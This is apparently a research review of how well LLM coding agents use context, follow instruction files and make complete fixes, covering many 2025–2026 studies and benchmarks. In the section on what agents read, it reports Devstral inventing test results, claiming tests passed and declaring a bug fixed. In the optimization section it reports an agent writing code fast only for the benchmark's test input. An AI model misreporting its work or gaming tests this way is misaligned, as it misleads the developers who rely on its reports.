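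When six outcomes change between runs, the total usually moves by less than six because some changes cancel out. If n outcomes change and each is equally likely to go up or down, the total typically moves by about the square root of n, and a move of twice that is still unremarkable. With six changes among 70 issues, a gap of about five is therefore unremarkable. At the same rate, 500 issues would have 43 changed outcomes, and two identical runs could easily differ by 13 issues, or 2.6 percentage points.

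Sepidband and colleagues didn't repeat any of their 61 versions, so the following comparison uses Sonnet 4.6's rate for GPT-5-mini. An average over 20 paired versions varies less than a single pair, so its range is narrower.

| Change in context | Gap in issues resolved | Gap that chance easily produces |
|---|---|---|
| No files → the files to change | +263 of 500 | 13 |
| Add import-linked files, average of 20 pairs | +4 of 500 | 3 |
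| Add model-chosen files, average of 20 pairs | +13 of 500 | 3 |
| Mark ten extra lines on either side, average of 12 pairs | −3 of 500 | 4 |
| Outlines → edited units alone | +2 of 70 | 5 |
| Whole files → edited units alone | +6 of 70 | 5 |

The gain from model-chosen files is well above the noise, and the gain from import-linked files is barely above it. The harm from marking extra lines is within the noise, as is the lead of the best single version, with 317 issues, over the next best, with 312. The best version's 63.4% is also the highest of 61 scores, so it probably benefited from luck and overstates what that combination would achieve on a second run. The six-issue gap in the bottom row is just above the noise, but using the repeat run would shrink it to four, and the location hint remains.

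Other studies have found similar or higher noise. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, 11.5% of outcomes changed between identical runs for one model and 12.7% for another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 set-ups, some 60,000 attempts in all. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences then led to different solutions. A model that writes one patch has fewer steps at which to diverge, so its results may vary less than an agent's.

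A model's total score can stay nearly the same across repeated runs while the issues it solves change. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports five runs on the same 500 issues that all scored between 79.6% and 80.6%. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks models for machine-checked proofs with their fixes, also found totals that stayed within a point. Yet in one of its set-ups, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 72.2% of the issues in at least one of four runs and on only 23.6% in all four. A table of totals can therefore support a conclusion about context, but a list of individual bugs that one prompt fixed and another didn't cannot.

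All of this concerns reruns on the same issues. The choice of issues adds further uncertainty, which is large with a sample of only 70. For example, Sam-Bodden's interval for whole files runs from 18% to 39%.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

The two studies varied different code. Sepidband and colleagues found that adding other files helped slightly, and files that a model had judged relevant raised the score most. Sam-Bodden found that most of the context could be removed, but the deleted code was the rest of the code in the files to be changed, which nobody had selected for relevance. For the billing bug, `refunds.py` is useful because it calls `round_money()`, but the thirty unrelated functions in `money.py` are not.

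The import-linked files fall in between. They added more text than the model-chosen files but produced about a third of the gain. An import is a real connection, but most imported files have nothing to do with the bug.

Even the useful files added many tokens. By Sam-Bodden's measure, GPT-5-mini used about 21,600 file tokens per resolved issue with only the files to change, and about 96,200 with the model-chosen files added. Based on the average gain of 13 issues, each additional resolved issue took roughly 1.7 million tokens. That might be worthwhile for a developer with a hard bug, but it is inefficient as a default. The extra files also came from a model that already knew the answer, so methods that have to choose files without an oracle will do worse per token.

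Neither experiment found a large average loss from extra code. The harm in `sympy-11618` is real if the result is repeatable, but cases like `django-12774` outnumbered such cases across the 500 issues. The prompts also told GPT-5-mini which files to prioritize, which probably protected it.

### Adding the wrong material on purpose

Surrounding code that wasn't selected for relevance is mostly harmless. A harder test is to add material that looks useful but isn't. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-V3 on 300 SWE-bench issues, using prompts that already contained the correct location. It started from the prompts of two repair programs, Agentless and ExpeRepair, and added evidence that other programs had gathered about the same bug, including links that a third program, KGCompass, found between the issue and particular functions.

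Each addition had two controls with the same number of tokens, one that replaced the evidence with uninformative filler and another that used evidence gathered for a different issue in the same project. An issue counts as resolved in the table if any of ten patches passed.

| Original prompt and source of the addition | Nothing added | Right evidence | Filler | Evidence for another issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
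| Agentless, from ExpeRepair | 51.0% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 47.3% |
| Agentless, from KGCompass | 51.0% | 60.7% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Agentless, from both | 51.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 21.0% |
| ExpeRepair, from Agentless | 48.7% | 52.3% | 44.7% | 44.3% |
| ExpeRepair, from KGCompass | 48.7% | 57.7% | 46.0% | 43.3% |
| ExpeRepair, from both | 48.7% | 59.0% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

The right evidence helped in every row. Filler had no effect on scores with the Agentless prompts and lowered scores with the ExpeRepair prompts by three or four points. Evidence for another issue was usually a little worse than filler. These losses are somewhat larger than those in the GPT-5-mini experiment, but the prompts averaged only 3,500 to 15,300 tokens, so the results don't show the effect of very long inputs.

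The exception is the fall from 180 issues repaired to 63 (21.0%) when wrong evidence replaced the right evidence. Most of the fall probably came from empty patches rather than bad fixes. At least one attempt produced an empty patch on 257 of the 300 issues, compared with 41 when the evidence was right. The wrong evidence could describe a different bug, so the model may have written nothing because its instructions conflicted. Zhao and colleagues also had to truncate the wrong evidence in 55% of these prompts to match the token count. Replacing either evidence source alone with evidence from the wrong issue lowered Agentless's repair rate by less than four points. The result from replacing both suggests that stale or mismatched notes in a prompt can hurt repair, but it is a poor guide to what happens when an agent opens an irrelevant file.

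Agentless resolved 180 issues when given the combined evidence, while separate prompts for each of the two sources resolved 196 between them. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that combining evidence can dilute it. But the two separate prompts had 20 attempts at each issue, against 10 for the combined prompt, and extra attempts help considerably. With the original Agentless prompt, going from one attempt to ten raised the share of issues resolved from 40.3% to 51.0%. Jha criticizes earlier localization studies more broadly for not checking whether a fresh attempt would have helped as much as a better location.

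Long test inputs can also reduce repair success. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) gave models a failing test input for each of 200 bugs, either in full or cut down to a smaller input that still triggered the failure. The prompts averaged 30.6 kilobytes with the full input and 6.4 with the reduced one. The full input consistently lowered success, while the reduced input gave the best result, with 25.5% of the bugs fixed within ten attempts. The paper attributes this to diluted attention, but a smaller failing input also makes the fault easier to reason about.

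Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the lowest repair rates, in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. For 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, they filled prompts to 64,000 tokens with the files to change and other code that a keyword search had ranked highly. Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7% in a single attempt. GPT-5-nano resolved none, although it had resolved 31% when it worked as an agent. They conclude that current models cannot use this much context for repairs across a repository.

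Their experiment lacks the control needed to support this, a run in which models get the same single attempt but see only the files to change. Many of the failures were also malformed patches that had wrong line numbers or named files that don't exist. The required patch format includes line counts, and a formatting mistake can make a correct fix fail. When Sam-Bodden had a model write that format directly, seven of nine patches failed to apply. GPT-5-mini, a larger model than GPT-5-nano, could instead quote the old lines and give their replacements. It resolved 59.4% of the issues with import-linked files of similar or greater length in the prompt. The difference between the two results can't be attributed to any one cause, but GPT-5-mini's result rules out 64,000 tokens as a general limit on repair.

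## What coding agents read and what they use

In a repair experiment, the researcher chooses what the model sees, but a coding agent finds code on its own. A log of the run shows which code the agent opened. It is much harder to tell which of that code the agent used, because the log records a line the same way whether or not it affected the patch.

### Comparing what agents open with what they need

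*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) has the most detailed records of this kind. It contains 1,136 issues from 66 projects in eight programming languages, taken from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks. Its builders preferred issues that few agents had solved and whose fixes touch several distant files, so the set is harder than its source benchmarks.

For each issue, experienced developers marked the gold context, the code needed to write the fix. They started from the gold patch and traced function calls, class inheritance and data flow outward from the changed lines. To check the result, they had GPT-5 write several patches, typically five, from the marked code alone. If at least one patch passed the official tests, a second developer removed anything redundant. If none did, two more developers marked the code afresh, and all three agreed on a final version. The average gold context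 is about 460 lines in four files.

An issue can have more than one correct fix, and a gold context traced from one of them might be unfair to an agent that finds another. The builders checked 82 issues that had two different working patches, and the gold contexts traced from the two patches overlapped by 95% on average.

While an agent worked, the benchmark's software recorded each stretch of code it opened. Before submitting a patch, the agent also had to list the line ranges it had used. Recall is the share of the gold context that appears in this list, and precision is the share of the list that belongs to the gold context. Usage drop compares the list with the log:

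usage drop = 1 − (gold lines in the agent's list ÷ gold lines the agent opened)

Suppose the gold context for the invoice bug has 40 lines: 10 in `money.py`, 20 in `invoices.py` and 10 in `refunds.py`. An agent opens all of `money.py` and `invoices.py` but not `refunds.py`, then lists 50 lines of `invoices.py`, including the 20 gold ones. It opened 30 gold lines and listed 20, so its usage drop is 1 − 20/30, or 0.33. Its recall is 20/40, or 50%, and its precision is 20/50, or 40%.

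Usage drop doesn't count needed code that the agent never opened, so an agent can get a worse score by reading more of the needed code. If this agent had opened only `invoices.py`, its usage drop would be zero, even though it would never have seen the faulty function. If it had also opened `refunds.py` and submitted the same list, its usage drop would be 0.5.

### Results on 500 issues

The builders ran four models on a 500-issue subset using mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that searches and reads code with ordinary shell commands. The "lines opened" column is the average number of reading steps times the average number of lines per step, so it is approximate and counts some lines more than once.

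| Model | Usage drop | Line recall | Line precision | Lines opened | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 700 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 430 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.431 | 31.3% | 52.9% | 200 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.435 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 265 | 40.2% |

The paper concludes that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it, and that this helps explain the low resolution rates of Gemini and Devstral. If the usage drop counts lines, the share of needed lines that each model opened is its line recall divided by one minus the drop. That share is about 72% for Devstral, 74% for GPT-5, 73% for Claude and 55% for Gemini. By this rough estimate, Devstral opened nearly as much of the needed code as the two leading models, GPT-5 and Claude, but listed much less of it, which makes the paper's explanation seem plausible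 for Devstral.

But the list is the agent's own account of what it used. The prompt asked for "ONLY the specific code sections" that the agent had examined to create its patch, and models may interpret that differently. A model that writes short lists will tend to have a high usage drop, low recall and high precision, even if everything it read influenced the patch. Gemini and Devstral fit that pattern, so their scores may partly reflect how they report what they used.

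Four models are also too few to establish a relationship between usage drop and resolution rate. The correlation is −0.90, but chance would produce one at least that strong about 10% of the time. The models fall into two pairs, and within each pair the model with the smaller drop resolved fewer issues, which is the opposite of the overall trend. The models also differ in ways other than their use of context, including how well they write code.

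Devstral often wrote a whole debugging session in one reply, including imagined results. In one logged reply to a Django issue, it wrote 107 commands and said the tests had passed. Mini-SWE-agent rejected the reply because it accepts only one command at a time. The model then declared the bug fixed and submitted. The paper suggests that Devstral may have seen benchmark tasks in training or may have learned a different command format. The same reply included a marker for opening 100 lines of a file. If the log counted such markers, it included code the model never saw, which could inflate the usage drop.

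A better test of use would remove the code that an agent opened but did not list, then check whether the agent still wrote the same patch. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they replaced evidence in a repair prompt, but the benchmark does not include a test of this kind.

### Does reading less help?

The two models with the highest line precision opened the fewest lines and resolved the fewest issues. Gemini opened about 200 lines per issue, less than half the length of an average gold context in the full benchmark, so on many issues it can't have seen all the code it needed. This is evidence that reading less is not always better, because an agent loses more by leaving out needed code than it gains from a short context.

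In the table, GPT-5 opened about 60% more lines than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but resolved fewer issues. Claude read in smaller pieces, taking about 14 steps of 30 lines each, compared with 6 steps of 119 lines for GPT-5. The paper attributes Claude's lead to this reading pattern, but comparing only two models can't separate the effect of reading habits from the effects of their other differences.

GPT-5 was also run in four agents with more complex ways of finding code. One of them, Prometheus, builds a graph of the repository and searches that graph.

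| Agent, all with GPT-5 | Line recall | Line precision | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (plain shell) | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

Agentless, Prometheus, SWE-agent and OpenHands all failed to beat the plain shell agent on line recall, and only Agentless had slightly higher precision. Prometheus resolved 20 more issues than the shell agent, but that four-point gap is within the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. SWE-agent and OpenHands listed much less of the needed code than the shell agent and still resolved nine more issues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes this as a general pattern, in which improving one stage, such as retrieval, often doesn't improve the final result.

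### Three failures up close

The paper traces three failed repairs, and in each one the agent missed code it needed. In one, Prometheus had to make Requests, a Python library for web requests, drop headers whose value was empty. It read the methods that get and set values in the library's own dictionary class, but not the one that creates the dictionary. Its patch passed the class a kind of input it can't accept, and 26 tests failed.

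Agentless failed at an earlier stage, when it selected files. A Django issue reported an error about two models sharing a database table, and Agentless selected ten files, half of them from the code that defines models. The error came from a separate module of checks, which Agentless never opened, so all its later work was on the wrong files. In the terms used for the billing bug, the checks module was code never shown to the language model.

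The third case is closest to the invoices example. Django was ignoring a time zone setting for several kinds of database. OpenHands searched for a function name that exists only in the MySQL code, so the search found only that code. It had listed the directories for SQLite and Oracle but did not open the relevant code in them. Although it reproduced the bug in SQLite, it fixed only the MySQL code.

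These cases are only examples, so they can't show how often agents fail because they never found the code and how often because they ignored code they had read. They do show that the usage drop doesn't account for a common-sense explanation for many failures, that the agent never opened the code it needed.

### Do standing instructions help?

Many projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It may describe the repository, give the commands for running tests, or set rules for naming and style. The agent's program usually loads the file at the start of each session, so the agent doesn't have to find it, and researchers can directly test whether the instructions change what the agent does.

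Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether files like AGENTS.md help agents fix bugs and add features. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, whose projects have no such files, and built 138 more from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written one. Four agent-model combinations attempted each task once with no file and once with a file the same model had generated. These combinations also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' file.

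| Share of the 138 new tasks solved | No file | File by the model | File by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average cost per task | $0.46 | $0.56 | $0.55 |

The model-written files lowered the average by about two points, and the developers' files raised it by about two. Either change could easily be chance (p = 0.37 and p = 0.21), but the gap between the two kinds of file is less likely to be (p = 0.038). On the SWE-bench tasks, model-written files barely changed the average (48.3%, against 48.8% without them). The increase in cost was much clearer, at about 20% for model-written files on both sets of tasks and 19% for the developers' files.

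The agents mostly followed the files, which explains the cost. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests, and searched and read more files. Removing the section on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks from $0.47 to $0.37, and its success rate changed little.

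Descriptions of the repository in instruction files didn't help agents find the right code. Agents took about as many steps to reach the first file that the developers had changed whether or not they had an instruction file, but GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with one. It sometimes searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the text was already in its context. The descriptions may have failed to help partly because they repeat the project's documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the rest of the documentation, the model-written instruction files improved results by 2.7% on average.

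These results provide little evidence about the effect of context length. The developers' files averaged 641 words, a tiny amount compared with the code an agent reads, and success did not depend on file length. The extra cost came from additional work, some of which may have been useful to developers even when it didn't make more tests pass.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models but far fewer tasks. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With at most 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In the near misses, agents failed because they chose the wrong design or made a mistake in the code, and no fact in the file would have prevented these failures. In one project,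 Claude Code ran the full test suite less often when the file included a warning that it took over 20 minutes.

### How often agents follow the rules

Code can pass its tests and still break a rule about style or documentation. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether agents had followed written instructions in 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) the agents made to 268 real projects. They extracted the instructions from the instruction files in force at the time and had a language model write a script to check each one. They could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant commit.

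On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. This split persisted when the researchers counted only instructions with at least five relevant commits. If a model forgot rules at random as its context grew, it would more often follow a given rule only some of the time.

The measurement is rough, though. The typical instruction had only three relevant commits, and about a quarter had just one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. In a sample of the scripts, 71.3% worked as intended. Many of the faulty ones treated an example in the instruction as a requirement, so they would report a violation every time. Other scripts approved a commit whenever they found no evidence either way. There was also no comparison with agents that had not seen the file, so some of the compliance may be ordinary good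 practice. Many rules, such as running a formatter, leave nothing in a commit to check.

### Losing an instruction during a session

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* provides the best measurement of how adherence to a rule declines within a session. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the instruction file told the agent to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The rule was easy to understand and check. Agents never wrote the comment in sessions without the file, so any use of it came from the instruction.

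In the main set of sessions, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. For example, an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Twenty functions later, the odds would be 4 × 0.944^20, or about 1.26 to 1, which is a 56% chance. The real decline was much less regular. Here is the share of functions that had the comment in one kind of file, the components that make up a web page:

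| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Rework a sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Add a sign-in system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

On the first two tasks, the agent added the comment at a high rate throughout in files that define whole pages and layouts, so it hadn't simply lost the instruction. Among sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still added the comment to 55% of the functions after it.

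The study didn't set out to measure this decline, and its author recommends an independent replication. The number of functions isn't the same as the length of the context, and the experiment didn't control for differences in purpose and location between earlier and later functions. Still, the study measured what the agents did, not just whether their reasoning mentioned the rule.

Making the instruction file longer had no detectable effect on compliance, which was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. A contradictory instruction in a second file also had no detectable effect. These results concern a single rule surrounded by other text, so they don't show how well an agent follows many rules at once. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) argues that having many rules is the more serious problem, because developers add instructions but rarely delete them, and models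 follow instructions less well as they accumulate.

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow many constraints at once. Each of its 100 tasks has about seven rounds of user requests and about 91 constraints on matters such as naming, file locations and the order of work. Even the best of the 11 models, GLM-5.2, broke about 20% of the constraints. Most models satisfied every constraint in fewer than 10% of rounds. A low rate is expected even from a model that meets most constraints, because a round has 13 on average. A model that met each one 80% of the time, independently, would meet all 13 only 5.5% of the time.

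Every model's compliance fell quickly in later rounds. Models kept following rules in the repository's instruction file more reliably than rules in the user's messages, and they had more trouble following changes to old rules than following new ones. Forgetting may not explain all of the decline, because the project grows with each round and the agent has more code to keep consistent. The study didn't test the same late requests in a fresh session, which would separate the two effects.

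Newer agents can keep track of a general goal over very long runs. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on building 3D browser games from specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words. Runs averaged about 1,000 model calls. According to the development logs, agents rarely lost track of the goal, but the best set-up still earned only 64.7 out of 100 for working game rules. Remembering the goal is probably easier than applying a small rule to every function, because the agent can see from the unfinished game what remains to be done.

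### What practitioners report

In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who wrote the coding tool aider, reported that every model, including GPT-4o, Sonnet and DeepSeek, seemed to get confused when given more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that models stopped obeying their system prompts and couldn't correctly find or copy code from the context. Many aider users had reported the same thing.

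User reports are the weakest evidence here. Users are more likely to write in when a tool fails, and they tend to supply more code when a job is hard. Nobody ran the same request with a shorter context, so we can't tell from the reports whether the failures came from context length, task difficulty or irrelevant files. The reports are useful because they describe symptoms people met in real work, including the loss of standing instructions, before most of the controlled studies existed.

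Gauthier's threshold no longer holds as a general limit. GPT-5-mini showed no loss in the repair experiment, where typical prompts were about twice that long, and a coding agent's session can exceed the threshold within a couple of small fixes.

The complaint about instructions has held up better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released a year after Gauthier's post, still stopped following a one-line rule partway through many sessions, after writing only a few functions. Developers therefore have reason to enforce important rules with automatic checks, whatever the size of the context. The case for starting a fresh session or compacting the conversation needs separate evidence, because both remove old material and can remove the rule with it.

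## Edits that fix one place and miss the rest

A myopic edit fits the lines around it but doesn't account for constraints or needed changes elsewhere in the system. Researchers can't directly observe a model overlooking something, so they look for signs of it in the finished patch.

| Sign | In the billing code | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A place that had to change stays the same | The patch adds a required argument to `round_money()` but updates only the call in `invoices.py` | Search for the other calls, or run a refund |
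| The patch breaks an existing rule | The new code returns the text "$21.49" where the rest of the program expects a number | Run the code that relies on the rule |
| The patch treats the symptom and leaves the cause | `invoices.py` does its own rounding, and `money.py` keeps its bug | Call `round_money()` directly |

The easiest check is to compare the files in the patch with the files that the developers changed, but this can reject a working fix. For example, a model could correct the rounding separately in `invoices.py` and `refunds.py`. Both amounts would come out right, even though the patch duplicates a rule and touches none of the files that the developers changed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025), Claude Code fixed 375 of 404 bugs but changed all of the developers' files on only 267, so at least 108 of its working fixes left out a file that the developers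 had edited.

### Failures on real GitHub issues

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied failed patches in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each attempt 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified issues three times, using the plain mini-SWE-agent. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. Three of the researchers read the logs and patches, compared them with the developers' fixes, and gave each failure one label for its earliest decisive mistake.

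| Where the attempt went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and logic: partial fix, wrong approach or hard-coded values | 90 | 37% |
| Grading: hidden requirements, strict formats, side effects or timing | 61 | 25% |
| Understanding: misread the issue or lacked specialist knowledge | 44 | 18% |
| Understanding: misled by a hint or an old TODO comment | 27 | 11% |
| Localization: missed a place that had to change | 17 | 7% |
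| Tool use | 4 | 2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding the faulty code is no longer the main obstacle, which is fair for the main file. But the count of 17 localization failures understates how often a fix was incomplete. A failure got that label only if the agent had neither read nor changed a place that needed editing. If the agent had read or changed the right place but completed only part of the fix, the failure counted as a partial fix, the largest group under strategy and logic. By subtraction, there were at least 41 partial fixes. Not all of them are myopic edits, because some miss only an unusual input to the function being edited.

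One of the localization failures closely resembles the invoices example. A Django issue asked for a new option, `violation_error_code`, on every kind of database constraint. The models added it to the general constraint class and to related classes in the same part of the project. They stopped looking once they had found a convincing place to edit, and consistently missed `ExclusionConstraint`, which works the same way but is stored with the PostgreSQL-specific code. The patches worked with Django's default settings but failed on PostgreSQL.

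A partial fix in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, shows that the two labels can overlap. The issue asked for extra header rows when writing a table to a text file. Claude changed the method that writes the table but not the one that reads it back. The `read` method still looked for data starting at the old line, so it tried to parse the new headers as numbers and crashed. Jiang and colleagues call this incomplete logic, but it could equally be called a missed location, since the developers' fix also changed `read`.

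In another 27 failures, nine for each model, the model followed a misleading remark. One example, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, concerns the ROC curve, a graph of how a classifier behaves as its threshold for a "yes" changes. The curve has to start with a threshold so high that nothing counts as a yes, and the library got one by adding 1 to the highest score. A user complained that this gave thresholds above 1 for probabilities, and suggested capping them at 1. Gemini added a cap, but the developers set the starting threshold to infinity, which works for any scores.

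This example is weaker than it seems, partly because Gemini's patch still produces a correct curve. Jiang and colleagues say its cap can stop the curve from starting in the right place, but the code they print adds 1 whenever the cap would be too low. The patch's defect is that a top score of exactly 1 still gives a threshold of 2, which the user had complained about. The issue's hint did shape the patch, but a model would also have had a hard time guessing that the tests required infinity.

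Hidden requirements can make a reasonable patch look narrow in the same way. Another Django issue asked for a fix to a `TypeError` crash, but the tests also required the code to handle `ValueError`, which the issue never mentioned. All three models failed at first, but all of them handled both errors once the researchers added a warning that issue descriptions may be incomplete and that tests often cover more. Some patches that look short-sighted may therefore result from models following the issue as written.

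The 243 failures are not independent, because each issue had nine attempts. Gemini failed 24 issues on all three tries, which accounts for 72 of its 82 failures. The Django constraint issue could account for up to nine of the 17 localization failures.

### Errors that only the surrounding code reveals

An agent in a large project may miss a constraint because it never opened the file. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding in a Bubble?*, removed that explanation by putting everything in one short prompt. They studied what happens when a programmer copies code that was correct where it came from into a class where it is wrong. Here is a function of the kind they use:

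```python
def add(states, stat):
    return states + stat
```

Adding with `+` works for ordinary numbers, but it can fail if the surrounding class packs several on/off statuses into one number, using 1 for the first, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. Adding status 2 to status 1 gives 3, which correctly means "both". Adding status 1 when it is already on gives 2, which switches the first status off and the second one on. Only the rest of the class shows that the code needs the bitwise operator `|`, which leaves a status on if it was already on.

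To produce many such errors, Zhang and colleagues took 410 methods from a set of Python classes and blanked out parts such as an operator, a condition or a return value. Four models filled in the blanks without seeing the class. The researchers kept the results that differed from the original at the blanked spot and failed the class's tests, which left 3,683 faulty pieces of code. They then gave the same four models the faulty code, the class and a description of what the method should do, and asked them to adapt the code to fit.

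The best of them, Kimi-K2, succeeded on 55.9% of the cases at the first attempt. The others, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, were within two points of it. When the researchers replaced each error with a blank, success rose to about 70%, so the presence of the plausible wrong code lowered first-try success by 23% on average. (This is a relative loss: GPT-4o fell from 68.7% to 53.2%.)

Some of that loss comes from having to find the error, since a blank shows the model exactly where to work. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the same locations to plant errors that can be spotted without reading the surrounding class, such as a function that makes three numbers and then checks that there are five. On matched cases, models did about 10% worse with the errors that depended on the surrounding class. The loss from an error being visible only from its surroundings is therefore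 probably closer to 10% than 23%.

The researchers then read 1,250 of the failed attempts. In nearly 60% of them, the model had copied the error into its answer. It assigned the copied code an average probability of 98%, so nothing in its output would have warned a programmer. The researchers also asked the models to explain their changes in 50 failures, and in 49 the model hadn't noticed the problem. In the status example, GPT-4o gave the wrong `+` a probability of 100%, but correctly chose `|` when the operator was blank or an obviously wrong minus sign.

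These were single classes, so a long context isn't needed to produce this kind of miss. The experiment was limited to four models from 2024 and 2025, which answered without running tests. The errors also came from those same models rather than from programmers, whose copied code might be wrong in more obvious ways.

### Bugs that need several edits

Running the tests gives an agent a second chance to notice what it missed. Nashid and colleagues collected 404 bugs, 372 in Java and 32 in Python, whose fixes each need at least two separate blocks of changed lines. They gave the bugs to four coding agents, whose final accuracy ranged from 27% to 93%.

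They report that accuracy consistently declined as the edits became more scattered. Regrouping their figures by whether the developers' fix stayed in one file gives a more mixed result:

| Agent and model | All 404 bugs | Fix in one file (266 bugs) | Fix in several files (138 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | 94.7% | 89.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% |
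| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 49.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | 30.5% | 20.3% |

The two weaker agents did much worse when the fix spanned several files, while Claude Code did slightly worse and Codex slightly better. Both leading agents scored lowest on the 15 most scattered bugs, of which Claude Code fixed 13 and Codex 11, but 15 bugs are too few to say much. Part of the gap between the agents comes from their models, since two of the agents ran on small, cheap ones.

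All four agents failed on the same twelve bugs. Seven of these needed changes in only one file. For seven, not all the same ones, at least one agent changed every file the developers changed. Eight came from one Java library for converting data formats, where the behaviour of a class depends on long chains of inherited rules. Difficult logic explains these failures better than the distance between edits does.

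The leading agents did well on Java bugs that seem likely to invite myopic edits, but their prompt said that the project had failing tests and supplied scripts to run them. An agent that fixed one place and missed another would still see a failure and could go back. In the billing code, the equivalent would be giving the agent a failing refund test. Jiang and colleagues' agents had no such help, because SWE-bench hides the tests that decide the result. The Java scores are therefore good evidence that strong agents can coordinate several edits when a failing test shows that the job is unfinished, but they don't show whether agents can work that out from the code alone.

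### Making slow code faster

Optimization is a useful test of the same habit, because a small local change often produces some improvement while the larger gain lies deeper in the system. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a project and a performance test, and requires it to come within 5% of the speed an expert developer achieved without breaking anything. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a project and a slow workload, and scores its speedup relative to an expert's.

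In early results on GSO, the best model, Claude 4.0, succeeded on under 5% of the 102 tasks. Agents often worked at the wrong level of the software. When the expert had changed C or C++ files, o4-mini left those files alone 40% of the time. It also sometimes overrode a slow function with a Python version that was fast only for the kind of input in the test. In SWE-fficiency, the model and the expert changed the same files over half the time, but more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the model never edited.

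A task from pandas, a data-analysis library, illustrates the shortcuts. Comparing two columns was slow because pandas converted the results into ordinary Python objects along the way. The expert removed the conversion in all cases, which made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patch was correct, but it added a fast route only for columns with no missing values, which made the workload 2.3 times faster.

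Bad localization was only part of the problem. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a written plan based on the expert's own change, including which files to edit, its success rate on a single attempt reached only 5.7%.

Scores have risen a lot since. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, collected public results up to 30 April 2026, by which time Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41% on GSO. They also found that both benchmarks are less reliable than their headline scores suggest. When they reran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine, only 39 of GSO's 102 patches and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 met their benchmark's own standard for a real improvement every time. In a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, 11 of 140 did.

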